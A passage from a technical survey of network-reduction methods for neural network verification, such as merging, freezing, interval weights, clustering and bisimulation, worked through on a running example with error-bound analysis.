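differs from ReLU(z) by at most −l·u/(2·(u − l)). For v2 on the unit square, l = −1 and u = 4, so the line is 0.8·z + 0.4 and the error is at most 0.4. If the neuron's input already carries an error from earlier removals, that error adds to the new one.

Small errors of this kind can grow a lot before they reach the output. On ACAS Xu with its full input domain, allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised the share of removed neurons from 4.2% to 4.6%, with a guaranteed bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing 0.01 raised the share to 4.9%, but the bound grew to 525.1. Lahav and Katz write that these bounds are far from tight, so the real errors may be much smaller, but a verifier can use only the bounds.

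### Freezing a neuron at one end of its range

For a one-sided property such as y ≤ 10, the simplified network may overestimate the output but must not underestimate it. Liu and colleagues use this in their tool NARv, which combines the max/min merge rule with an operation called Freeze. Freeze replaces an inc neuron with an upper bound on its value over P and a dec neuron with a lower bound. Neither change can lower the output, so the frozen network over-approximates the original on P. Unlike the merge rule, Freeze also works when the previous layer's values are negative.

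A second operation, Propagate, gets rid of the constant. If neuron j has the constant value a, every neuron q in the next layer receives a new bias:

b′(q) = b(q) + w(j,q)·a

This introduces no further error, and j can then go.

Liu and colleagues compare freezing with merging on a network with two inc neurons, a = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) and b = ReLU(4·x1 − 3·x2 + 2). The network outputs 2·a + b. On the unit square, a lies between 0 and 2.

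| Network | Formula | Output at (1, 1) | Largest output on the unit square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·a + b | 5 | 10 |
| a and b merged | 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2 + 2) | 15 | 18 |
| a frozen at 2 | 4 + b | 7 | 10 |

Merging does badly here because the two neurons have very different incoming weights. Freezing doesn't depend on how similar the neurons are, and it is exact wherever the frozen neuron equals its bound. Neuron a reaches its bound of 2 at (1, 0), where the original output is largest, so freezing it leaves the maximum unchanged.

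In the running example, freezing v1 at 1 and v3 at 2 leaves 3 + v2, whose maximum is 7, so a network with one hidden neuron is enough to prove y ≤ 10. The one-neuron network from merging reached 12, so it could not prove this bound. Freezing v2 as well leaves the constant 7, which is the interval bound computed earlier. Freezing some of the neurons is therefore a compromise between analysing the network exactly and only propagating bounds.

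Liu and colleagues state their lemma about Freeze for each input x, but its bounds hold only on P, so the result also holds only there. For example, at (2, 0), which is outside the unit square, the original network in the table returns 16 and the frozen one returns 14.

### Why one set of bounds is enough

NARv calculates the bounds once, on the original network, using symbolic intervals from the tool ReluVal. This looks risky because merging neurons in an early layer changes the values in later layers, where a neuron may then exceed its old upper bound.

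For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, let r1 = ReLU(x) and r2 = ReLU(1 − x), and let the output be s = ReLU(r1 + r2), which is always 1. Merging r1 and r2 gives ReLU(x + 1) with outgoing weight 2, so s can now reach 4. Freezing s at its old bound of 1 then lowers the output of the current network, so this step by itself is not an over-approximation. But the final network returns 1, which is still a correct upper bound for the original.

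Liu and colleagues prove that this always works, for any mixture of merging and freezing steps. Their argument reorders the steps:

1. Freeze changes only the incoming weights and the bias of the neuron itself. Doing all the freezing before all the merging therefore gives the same final network.
2. Let the freezing run from the last hidden layer back to the first. When a neuron's turn comes, every layer before it is still in its original state, so the original bounds hold for it and freezing it is safe.
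3. The merging steps come afterwards, and each of them raises the output or leaves it unchanged.

The tool doesn't have to carry out the steps in this order, as long as the order exists and leads to the same network. Propagate would invalidate the first point because it changes the biases of the next layer, so NARv runs it only once, just before calling the verifier.

Keeping the old bounds saves time and can give a tighter network. If the tool had recalculated the range of s after the merge, it would have frozen s at 4 instead of 1.

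### Keeping the whole range

Freeze needs the inc and dec labels, so it has to start again when the property changes. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, avoid the labels by keeping both ends of each range. They gather neurons into buckets. A bucket with value c and tolerance δ contains the neurons of one layer whose ranges on P lie entirely within [c − δ, c + δ]. The tool deletes these neurons and replaces the bias of the next layer with an interval:

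b̂ = b + W_B·I_B

Here I_B holds the ranges of the deleted neurons and W_B their outgoing weights. The weights of all other neurons stay the same.

The method is sound because, for every x in P, the deleted neurons' values h_B lie in I_B. Their contribution to the next layer, W_B·h_B, therefore lies in W_B·I_B, so the set computed for that layer contains its true values. Propagation through each later layer preserves this containment, so the output set contains N(x). The argument holds for any activation function, including tanh without any shift, and for any number of outputs.

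In the running example on the unit square, a bucket with c = 0 and δ = 2 contains v1, with range [0, 1], and v3, with range [0, 2], but not v2. Deleting v1 and v3 leaves v2 + [0, 3]. At (1, 0) this gives [4, 7], and the true value is 7.

Ladner and Althoff describe this as merging, but the value c doesn't appear in the formula. Each deleted neuron contributes its own range, whichever bucket it was in, so the buckets only determine which neurons to delete. When they centre buckets on the neurons' own ranges, they use a bucket only if it holds more than one neuron. This rule looks unnecessary, because deleting a lone neuron with an equally narrow range would be just as sound.

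Buckets can be static or dynamic. Static buckets sit where the activation function levels off, at 0 and 1 for sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU. With δ = 0, the static bucket for ReLU removes exactly the neurons that the bounds show to be inactive, without error. Dynamic buckets are centred on the neurons' ranges.

The tool sets δ automatically. The user, or an outer loop, specifies what fraction ρ of the neurons should remain. The tool multiplies δ by 10 until few enough neurons remain, then narrows it down by repeated halving. The outer loop starts with a very small ρ and raises it whenever verification fails. At ρ = 1, the loop is back to the original network.

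Ladner and Althoff reduce each layer during verification, which tracks sets of values as zonotopes. Before pushing a zonotope through the next layer, the tool encloses it in a box, computes interval ranges one layer ahead and deletes the neurons that fall into buckets. It then pushes the zonotope through the remaining neurons, so it never builds the zonotope for the full layer. The interval ranges can be wider than those the zonotope itself would give, but they take very little computation.

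To measure the effect of δ, they used MNIST classifiers with six layers of 200 neurons and 100 correctly classified images. The table gives the share of neurons that remained and the number of images they could verify with the reduced network, as a percentage of the number they could verify with the original. The first column is the largest change allowed in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pixel change | δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: still verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: still verified |
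|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

For the sigmoid network, a larger δ removes more neurons but loses more proofs. For the ReLU network, δ hardly changes how many neurons remain, because most of the removed neurons are inactive. In one case the largest δ leaves more neurons (31% instead of 28%). Ladner and Althoff explain that large errors in early layers widen the ranges in later ones, so fewer neurons there fit into a bucket. A smaller region helps the ReLU network much more than a larger δ does.

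### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and all neurons in a channel use the same weights. If two neighbouring patches are similar, so are the corresponding outputs. Photographs contain many such patches, for example in a blue sky. These similar outputs can have any value, so in a convolutional sigmoid network very few neurons fall into static buckets, while many fall into dynamic ones.

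The bucket formula works unchanged for convolutional layers, since they are linear layers with many zero weights. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, Ladner and Althoff kept about 10% of the neurons on average. The method can also be applied to the input pixels. For one MNIST network, this left an average of 28 of the 784 input dimensions and cut the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

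They believed their reduction method was the first to explicitly consider convolutional networks, but Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) had already published a different one in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*. This earlier method cuts all the incoming edges of a neuron and turns it into an extra input, which may take any value within the bounds proved for it on P. Any combination of values that the original neurons can produce is still possible, so an UNSAT verdict also holds for the original network.

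Such a free value can give a tighter bound than a constant or an interval bias. Suppose a neuron h with range [0, 1] feeds two neurons, p = ReLU(h) and q = ReLU(h), and the output is p − q, which is always 0. If h is a free input, p and q still receive the same value, so the output stays 0. With interval biases, p and q vary independently, and the upper bound on the output rises to 1. Freeze also gives 1, because it splits h into an inc copy fixed at 1 and a dec copy fixed at 0. However, the free input gives the verifier one more variable to handle.

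Freeing a single neuron saves little work by itself. The saving comes from removing earlier neurons that no longer have any path to the output. In a fully connected network, one neuron that keeps its incoming edges is enough to prevent the removal of any neuron in the earlier layers. In a convolutional network, each neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer, so it preserves only the earlier neurons that feed it, directly or through other neurons.

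Ostrovsky and colleagues start by freeing a whole layer, the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. (A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of a small group of values.) They remove everything before that layer, and the verifier examines only the rest of the network, with a box of possible values as its input. If it finds a spurious counterexample, the tool reconnects neurons together with their cones. Because the method depends heavily on the box, they also derive tighter linear bounds for max-pooling. In one small example, these lower the upper bound on the output from 7 to 6.5.

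They ran 900 robustness queries on three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, with a limit of one hour each. Marabou alone solved 506, and with the reduction it solved 573. The 573 break down as follows:

| How the tool settled the query | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| While computing bounds | 147 | 0 |
| With the whole layer free | 349 | 9 |
| After reconnecting some neurons | 17 | 5 |
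| On the original network | 13 | 33 |

Most proofs needed only the bounds of the removed layers, but finding most counterexamples required the original network. Reconnecting only some of the neurons decided just 22 queries.

### Reusing a reduced network

In a robustness query, P is a small region around one image, so a network reduced for that image is generally of no use for another. The reduced network remains valid on every subset of P, because bounds that hold on P also hold on its subsets. Verifiers that repeatedly split the input region can therefore reuse it. For one ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network once, to 61% of its neurons, and used the result on all the pieces. The average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the reduction. Recalculating the bounds on each piece would have made more neurons stable, as the experiment with 32,768 boxes showed,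 but it would have required extra computation for every piece.

Ladner and Althoff also tried reusing a reduced network for a controller that flies a simulated quadrotor. The verifier computes the set of states the quadrotor can reach and repeatedly evaluates the controller on that set. After four seconds, when the quadrotor had nearly settled at its target altitude, they enlarged the current set by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for the enlarged set. The verifier could use the reduced controller for 60% of the remaining evaluations. Whenever the reachable set left the enlarged set, the verifier had to return to the original controller, but only for a single step each time.

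## Merging similar neurons and adding an error bound

The max/min merge rule needs inc and dec labels, which depend on the property. A tool can avoid these labels by building a smaller network A that stays close to the original network N and bounding the distance between the two. Suppose |A(x) − N(x)| ≤ e for every x in P. If a sound verifier shows that A never exceeds c − e on P, then N never exceeds c on P. If A(x) > c + e for some x in P, then N(x) > c, so x is a real counterexample. The hard part is finding an e that holds on all of P and is small compared with the margin.

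### Interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, put the error into the weights. They merge groups of neurons within each layer and give every edge of the new network a range of weights. An edge from group G to group H gets the range

[|G|·w_min, |G|·w_max]

where |G| is the number of neurons in G, and w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights on the original edges from G to H. The bias of H ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in H. If G has two neurons and the four original edges have weights 7, 8, 10 and 11, the new edge gets [14, 22].

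The result is an interval neural network. Its output for an input x is the set of all values that can result from picking one number from each range and running the network as usual.

The factor |G| is easy to forget, but omitting it can change the network's output. If an input of 1 feeds two neurons that both feed one output, and all weights are 1, the network outputs 2. Merging the two neurons without the factor leaves a single path whose weights are both 1, so the network outputs 1.

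The proof of soundness uses averages. Suppose the neurons in G have nonnegative values v_1, …, v_n with average v̄, and outgoing weights w_1, …, w_n. The sum of w_i·v_i lies between n·w_min·v̄ and n·w_max·v̄, so some weight in the new range, multiplied by v̄, gives exactly the original sum. The merged neuron can take the value v̄ because its incoming ranges let it reach every value between the smallest and largest original values. So for each input x, some choice of weights reproduces N(x), though different inputs may need different choices.

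Merging v1 and v3 in the running example gives

2·ReLU([1, 2]·x1 + [−3, −2]·x2) + v2

At (1, 0) this returns the interval [6, 8], which contains the true value, 7, obtained when the weight on x1 is 1.5. Merging all three neurons gives [3, 12] there. The max/min rule produced the same two bounds, 3 and 12, but needed a separate network for each. The interval network needs no labels, bounds all outputs at once and can be used to check any property.

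But the interval rule can be less precise than the max/min rule. If two inc neurons always have the same value and their outgoing weights are 1 and 5, the max/min rule adds the weights and introduces no error. The interval rule gives the merged neuron an outgoing weight in the range [2, 10], so when both original neurons equal 1, the output ranges from 2 to 10 instead of being 6.

To find the largest output, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the interval network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Treating each weight as a variable would multiply two unknowns, the weight and the neuron's value, and the problem would no longer be linear. They avoid this by constraining the neuron's value directly. For the merged neuron h above, the constraints are:

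- x1 − 3·x2 ≤ h and 0 ≤ h
- h ≤ 2·x1 − 2·x2 + M·q and h ≤ M·(1 − q)

Here q is 0 or 1, and M is a number larger than any value that can occur. When q = 0, h lies between the sums for the lowest and highest weights, and when q = 1, h is zero. Each merged neuron needs only one variable like q, so merging makes the program easier to solve.

Like the max/min rule, these constraints assume that the incoming values are non-negative, which Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not mention. If an input x is −1 and the weight range is [−1, 1], the constraints require h ≥ 1 and h ≤ 0. No h satisfies both, so the solver excludes this input and would miss a violation there. Shifting the inputs fixes this problem too.

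They report results for one ACAS Xu network, which they reduced to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons (apparently per layer), with 30 random groupings for each size. The solver took most of the time, and its time rose steeply with the number of abstract neurons. It did not finish on the unreduced network. The upper bound on the output fell sharply over the first few increases in size, then more slowly. Even with two abstract neurons, some groupings gave an upper bound twice as high as others. The lower bound was always 0, which is uninformative because their definition also applies a ReLU to the output layer. They did not test whether any range was narrow enough to prove a safety property.

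### Other sets of weights

An interval network allows combinations of weights that no original neuron had. In the running example, v1 has weights (1, −2) and v3 has weights (2, −3), but the merged neuron can also have weights (2, −2). Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise the construction so that a layer's weights can come from other kinds of sets, such as octagons, which also limit the sum and difference of any two weights.

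The weights of v1 and v3 each add up to −1. An octagon can represent this constraint, so it excludes (2, −2). At (1, 0.5), where the original network returns 4, the upper bound falls from 5.5 with intervals to 4.5 with an octagon. At (1, 0) the bound stays at 8, so the octagon makes no difference for the property y ≤ 10.

The set of weights must include mixtures of the original ones. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a tool merges the two neurons but keeps only the original weights, 1 and −1. At x = 1 the merged network can return 2 or 0, but not the correct answer, 1, which needs a weight of 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for convex sets, which include intervals, octagons and general polyhedra, a tool can compute the enclosure from the finitely many original combinations, because a convex set that contains these also contains all their mixtures.

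They also prove that the construction is sound for every activation function σ that meets two conditions:

- σ is never negative.
- For any numbers a_1 ≤ … ≤ a_n, there is a b between a_1 and a_n such that σ(b) is the average of σ(a_1), …, σ(a_n).

The second condition lets the merged neuron take the average value that the proof needs. All continuous functions satisfy it. If σ fails it, then there is some network and some grouping for which the merged network misses the true output, just as for functions that take both positive and negative values. Both results hold for every weight domain at least as precise as intervals, so octagons don't help with the earlier leaky ReLU and threshold examples. (Functions that are never positive fall between the two theorems, but the proof works for them as well, because it only needs all the values to have the same sign.)

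Shifting the function deals only with negative values. Sotoudeh and Thakur deal with a jump by letting the function return any value in the gap. For example, a threshold function that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 1 may return anything between 0 and 1 at that point, including the average that was missing.

They ran no verification experiments and left the effect on running time to later work. A verifier would also have to support octagons or polyhedra of weights, which are harder to encode than the simple ranges above.

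### Clustering neurons that behave alike on data

Grouping neurons at random loses precision unnecessarily, and the weights alone may not show which neurons behave alike. *DeepAbstract* therefore compares neurons by their values on a set X of inputs, usually taken from the training data. It records a list of values for each neuron, then applies k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping nearby points, to the lists in each layer. The neuron closest to the centre of a cluster represents that cluster. *DeepAbstract* keeps this neuron's incoming weights, replaces its outgoing weights with the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights, and removes the other neurons in the cluster.

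The abstract network has ordinary weights, so any verifier can handle it, but its output may be above or below the original's. To bound the error, let ε_i be the distance between the list of neuron i and the list of its representative. The error then grows from layer to layer:

err(next layer) ≤ |W|·err(this layer) + ε(next layer)

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The weights magnify the errors from earlier layers, and each layer adds its own clustering error.

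The paper gives a second formula for robustness queries, where the inputs also vary. It multiplies the signed weight matrices of all layers by the input change δ and takes the absolute value only at the end, which can give a false bound. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product of the matrices is 1 − 1 = 0, so the formula gives a bound of 0 on the output change, but moving x from 0 to δ changes the output by |δ|. Taking absolute values in every layer would fix this.

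The experiments use a different method, proof lifting. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, computes ranges for the neurons of the abstract network. Proof lifting recomputes these ranges layer by layer, widening each representative's range by ε so that it also covers the neurons it replaced. In a small example from the paper, DeepPoly bounds the score of the right class to [5, 13] and that of the wrong class to [0, 4], which proves the abstract network robust. After widening, the right class has a lower bound of 5 − 2ε and the wrong class has an upper bound of 4 + ε, so the proof carries over to the original network only if ε is below 1/3.

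The next table shows results on 200 images for an MNIST classifier with six layers of 300 neurons. The first row is for DeepPoly on the original network.

| Neurons removed in layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Share of all neurons | Images proved robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 197 | 48 |
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
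| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the abstract network robust for 196 images, but none of these proofs carried over to the original network. The number that carried over fell sharply because another 50 neurons were removed from layer 4 and then another 25 from layer 3. Errors from these layers pass through more layers than errors from layers 5 and 6.

When the only requirement was that test accuracy fall by at most one percentage point, the same method removed 39.9% of the neurons from a network of this size, and 61.7% from one with 1,000 neurons per layer. By contrast, Ladner and Althoff say that 80 to 90% of the neurons remain with formal error bounds.

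The definition of ε contributes to this, because ε is a Euclidean distance over all samples and so grows with the number of samples. If two neurons differ by 0.1 on each of 100 samples, ε is 1, ten times the largest observed difference.

A more serious problem is that ε can also be too small. The proof that lifting is sound assumes that widening a representative's range by ε covers the ranges of the neurons it replaced over the whole region. But ε comes from the samples, and the neurons may differ more at other inputs. In the running example, let v1 represent both itself and v3, which gives the network 2·v1 + v2 with a maximum of 6. The error is v3 − v1. If the samples include (1, 0), where v1 is 1 and v3 is 2, then ε is at least 1 and the resulting bound, y ≤ 7 or higher, is correct. But both neurons are zero on two thirds of the unit square. If all samples come from there, ε is 0 and the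 method would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 6. The same could happen in the experiments, so even the proofs for 195 images hold only if the measured distances also hold at inputs that were not sampled.

A tool could close this gap by proving a bound on the distance instead of measuring it. Two ReLU outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. The inputs of v3 and v1 differ by (2·x1 − 3·x2) − (x1 − 2·x2) = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1 on the unit square. So v3 − v1 is at most 1 everywhere on the square, which proves that y ≤ 6 + 1 = 7. The max/min rule gave a looser bound of 8 after merging the same two neurons. In deeper layers, the same calculation works with the ranges of the previous layer's neurons, though these ranges widen from layer to layer.

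Ladner and Althoff use such proven ranges in their buckets. They report sound reductions on variants of the same networks, similar to those that *DeepAbstract* achieved without a formal guarantee.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Clustering cannot merge two neurons if one is always three times the other, because their values are far apart. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, remove this limitation in their tool LiNNA. They keep some neurons in each layer, called the basis, and replace each of the others with a weighted sum of basis neurons. If neuron i is approximately Σ α_j·v_j, the tool deletes it and changes the outgoing weights of each basis neuron j:

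w(j,q) becomes w(j,q) + α_j·w(i,q) for every neuron q in the next layer

One basis neuron can help to replace many others, so a layer needs fewer of them than it would need cluster representatives.

The running example shows how well this can work. Where all three neurons are active, v3 = (10/7)·v1 + (1/7)·v2 exactly. Deleting v3 gives

(17/7)·v1 + (8/7)·v2

Elsewhere on the unit square, the combination is never smaller than v3 and exceeds it by at most 10/21, or about 0.48. This network therefore over-approximates the original, and its maximum is 7, the same as the original's. None of the networks with two hidden neurons produced by the max/min rule had a maximum below 8.

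LiNNA records each neuron's values on a sample, as in clustering, and chooses the coefficients α_j that minimise the squared error. Finding the best basis of a given size is NP-complete, so Chau and colleagues tried two approximate methods. A greedy search repeatedly drops the neuron whose removal causes the smallest error, while a simpler heuristic keeps the neurons whose values vary most. On an MNIST classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, the greedy search took 47 seconds on average and the heuristic took 1 second. Minimising absolute instead of squared errors requires linear programming, which took 5,130 seconds with the greedy search and 2 seconds with the heuristic, and was no more accurate.

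On MNIST, accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 60% of the neurons had been removed, and the LiNNA networks were more accurate than *DeepAbstract*'s at every size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had no such stable range. Chau and colleagues measured accuracy on test images and did not connect LiNNA to a verifier, so the results show how much redundancy the networks contain, but not how many properties one could prove.

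They do give an error bound:

‖A(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ b·(1 − a^(L−1)) / (1 − a), with a = λ·(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ·‖W‖·ε

L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers. λ is the maximum steepness of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, and η is an upper bound on the weights that the replacements add. ε is the largest difference between a deleted neuron and its replacement.

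The bound holds for every input at which the differences are at most ε. Checking the differences on a finite sample establishes the bound only for that sample, where it is of little use because one can run both networks and compare their outputs. The bound becomes a guarantee for verification if one proves that the differences are at most ε on the whole region, as in the running example. An unrepresentative sample can mislead here too. If all the samples come from the part of the square where v1 and v3 are zero, the best replacement for v3 is zero, and the resulting network v1 + v2 has a maximum of 5.

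Chau and colleagues found that the error on images they had not used for the reduction never much exceeded the error measured on the sample, and was mostly much smaller. They suggest this could help transfer conclusions to the original network. The result is good evidence about typical images, but a verifier has to account for untypical ones too.

Even with a proven ε, the bound grows quickly with depth. For example, if a network shaped like ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, has weights of only 0.1 or −0.1, then ‖W‖ is 5 and L is 8. The bound is then about 98,000 times ε, even with η = 0. Chau and colleagues themselves call the theoretical bound "still not very practical".

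### Bisimulation: comparing weights instead of data

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, avoids samples by comparing the neurons' weights. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where a bisimulation groups states that behave identically at every step. For a neural network, it is a grouping of the neurons in each layer such that any two neurons in the same group have:

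- the same activation function,
- the same bias, and
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

Two neurons can meet the last condition without having the same weights. If one has weights 1 and 3 on its inputs from two neurons in the same group, and the other has weights 2 and 2, both totals are 4. The two neurons in the earlier group always have equal values, so only the total matters and the later neurons are also equal. The reduced network has one neuron per group and uses the totals as its weights.

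The reduced network gives the same outputs as the original for every input, so both SAT and UNSAT verdicts carry over. There is a unique smallest such network, which Prabhakar's algorithm finds by starting with one group per layer and splitting any group whose neurons differ. Its running time is at most proportional to n̂·(m + n·log n), where n is the number of neurons, m the number of edges and n̂ the number of neurons in the reduced network. But training rarely produces the exact equality this method needs, and Prabhakar acknowledges that for many networks no such grouping merges many neurons.

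The approximate version, δ-bisimulation, allows biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to δ. The reduced network can take its biases and weights from any member of a group, so it is no longer unique. A coarsest grouping may not exist either. For example, with δ = 0.2 and three neurons whose incoming weights are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, a tool can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three.

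For an input x and a network with k layers after the input layer, the outputs differ by at most

((2a)^k − 1)·b / (2a − 1), with a = λ·S·w and b = λ·(G·Λ·‖x‖ + 1)·δ

S is the size of the widest layer, w the largest absolute weight, and G the largest number of groups in any layer. Λ is a Lipschitz constant for the network, which limits how fast its values can change with the input. (The published formula has 2/a in place of 2a in the power. Chau and colleagues point out the misprint, and the steps of Prabhakar's proof confirm their reading.)

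The formula can also fail when biases are not zero, because it bounds the hidden values by Λ·‖x‖, and biases can make them large even at x = 0. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 100 and does not depend on the input. It feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 1.1, and the output is their sum, 210. Merging these two neurons with δ = 0.1 and keeping the weight 1 gives 200. The error is 10, while the formula allows about 2.5. Using proven ranges for the hidden values instead of Λ·‖x‖ would fix this.

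The repaired bound would still be very loose. For the network with 50 neurons per layer and weights of size 0.1, 2a is 10 and k is 7, so the error bound is about 1.1 million times b. Chau and colleagues consider their bound better because it covers a set of inputs and doesn't need the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is hard to compute. But their bound requires finding ε, whereas δ can be read directly from the weights.

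Prabhakar reports no experiments. Chau and colleagues implemented the bisimulation method and found that it took only 1 to 2 seconds, but that the reduced networks were less accurate than those produced by *DeepAbstract* and LiNNA. For networks with 400 or more neurons, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while bisimulation could remove 55%. Weights are a safer basis for a guarantee, but on typical images the neurons' values are a better guide to which neurons can be removed.

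### Bounding the difference directly

The formulas above are loose because they multiply the worst case of each layer by the worst case of the next. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) avoids them by building a combined network that feeds the same input to the original and the smaller network and subtracts their outputs. A reachability method then computes a set certain to contain every difference that a given set of inputs can produce, and the largest absolute value in that set serves as e. The two networks must have the same number of inputs, and the smaller one may not have more hidden layers than the original. The method works however the smaller network was obtained, so it could also turn a clustered network or one from LiNNA into a sound basis for a proof.

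The method must track how the outputs of the original and smaller networks vary together. In the running example, with 2·v1 + v2 as the smaller network, plain interval arithmetic bounds the original output to [0, 7] and the smaller network's output to [0, 6], so it bounds their difference to [−6, 7]. This proves only y ≤ 6 + 7 = 13, which is worse than ignoring the smaller network. In fact, v2 cancels out of the difference, leaving v3 − v1, which lies in [0, 1]. A method that accounts for this cancellation proves y ≤ 6 + 1 = 7.

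The combined network contains every neuron of the original, so computing e takes more work than running the same method once on the original alone. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a single query. But e depends only on the two networks and the region, so the same e can be reused for every property checked on that region.

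## Where precision is lost

The excess of an abstract network A over the original network N at an input x is A(x) − N(x). If A over-approximates N, the excess is never negative, but a proof fails if the excess pushes A(x) above the bound being proved at any input in the region P. Excess has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, shrinking P greatly reduces the excess from frozen neurons but hardly affects the excess from merged ones.

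### Weights from different neurons

The max/min rule takes the largest incoming weight on each input separately, even if these weights come from different neurons. The resulting excess has a simple upper bound. Take a group of inc neurons in the last hidden layer. Neuron k has incoming weights w_kp, bias b_k and outgoing weight a_k ≥ 0. The merged neuron has weights M_p and bias B, and the incoming values x_p are non-negative. The merged neuron's weighted sum then exceeds that of neuron k by

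Σ_p (M_p − w_kp)·x_p + (B − b_k)

and no term in this expression is negative. ReLU can narrow the gap between two numbers but never widens it, so the merged neuron's value exceeds v_k by at most the same amount. In the merged network, a_k multiplies the merged value instead of v_k. Adding up the whole group gives

A(x) − N(x) ≤ Σ_k a_k·[Σ_p (M_p − w_kp)·x_p + (B − b_k)]

The bound is exact wherever all the neurons in the group are active, because ReLU then changes nothing.

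When all three neurons of the running example merge, the merged weights are 4 and −1. Neuron v1 contributes 3·x1 + x2 to the bound, v2 contributes nothing and v3 contributes 2·x1 + 2·x2, for a total of 5·x1 + 3·x2. At (1, 0) the bound is 5, which equals the actual excess of 12 − 7 = 5. At (1, 1) the bound is 8 but the actual excess is 9 − 3 = 6, because v1 and v3 are inactive there.

The formula also shows which weights and biases cause the excess. In the example that Liu and colleagues use to compare merging with freezing, merging causes an excess of 10 at (1, 1). The weights on x1 account for 6 of this, the weights on x2 for 2 and the biases for 2.

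The sum over p makes merging especially imprecise in wide layers. Suppose two neurons each have 50 inputs equal to 1, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their weighted sums typically have a magnitude of about 0.7. The larger of two such weights exceeds either one by 0.05 on average, so the merged sum is about 2.5 higher than each original sum. If many such neurons merge, nearly every merged weight is 0.1 and the merged sum approaches 5. Trained weights are not random, and a tool can look for neurons with similar weights. But for dissimilar neurons, the excess grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the original sums typically grow only with the square root of that number.

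### Ranges that ignore the input

A frozen neuron keeps its extreme value at every input. The network 3 + v2, which remains after freezing v1 and v3 in the running example, has the correct maximum but is too high elsewhere. At (0, 1), for instance, it returns 3, while the original returns 0. This excess doesn't prevent a proof of y ≤ 10, or even y ≤ 7, because the original output is low wherever the excess is large.

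Freezing loses more precision when two terms should cancel. Suppose the output is 2·v1 − v3. Whenever v1 is positive, x1 is greater than 2·x2, so v3 is positive too and the output equals −x2. The output therefore never exceeds 0. Freezing v3 at its lower bound of 0 leaves 2·v1, which reaches 2, and freezing v1 at its upper bound of 1 leaves 2 − v3, which also reaches 2. The frozen network loses the fact that v3 is always at least twice v1. Better ranges for the individual neurons cannot restore it, because both ranges are already as tight as possible.

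A smaller input region P can make freezing more precise, but it doesn't change the merged network, because the merge rule doesn't use P. For example, let x1 lie between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. Then v1 lies between 0.7 and 1 and v3 between 1.5 and 2, so freezing both in the original example causes an excess of at most 0.8. Merging all three neurons still causes an excess of between 4.5 and 5.3. Even if P were the single point (1, 0), the merged network would return 12 instead of 7. This is a serious drawback for local robustness queries, where P is usually tiny.

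### Two values for one neuron

The inc and dec copies of a neuron start out with the same value, but after merging they can have different values.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, let g = ReLU(x) and h = ReLU(2·x), and let p and q both equal ReLU(g + h). The network's output, p − q, is always 0. Since p is inc and q is dec, g and h each split into an inc copy that feeds p and a dec copy that feeds q. Merging the inc copies gives ReLU(2·x) with outgoing weight 2, which raises p from 3·x to 4·x. Merging the dec copies gives ReLU(x) with outgoing weight 2, which lowers q from 3·x to 2·x. At x = 1 the abstract network returns 2. It computes p as if g were 2 and q as if g were 1, but g cannot have both values for the same input.

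The interval weights of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal avoid this particular loss because they need no copies. A single merged neuron, with a value between x and 2·x, feeds both p and q with weight 2. As long as the verifier represents this neuron by one variable, as their encoding does, p − q is 0 whatever the neuron's value.

### How an early excess grows

If a tool also merges neurons in earlier layers, the incoming values are already wrong when they reach a later merge. Let u_p be the original value of neuron p in the previous layer and d_p ≥ 0 the distance by which merging has moved it, upwards for an inc neuron and downwards for a dec neuron. The merged neuron's weighted sum then exceeds that of inc neuron k by at most

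Σ_p (M_p − w_kp)·u_p + (B − b_k) + Σ_p |M_p|·d_p

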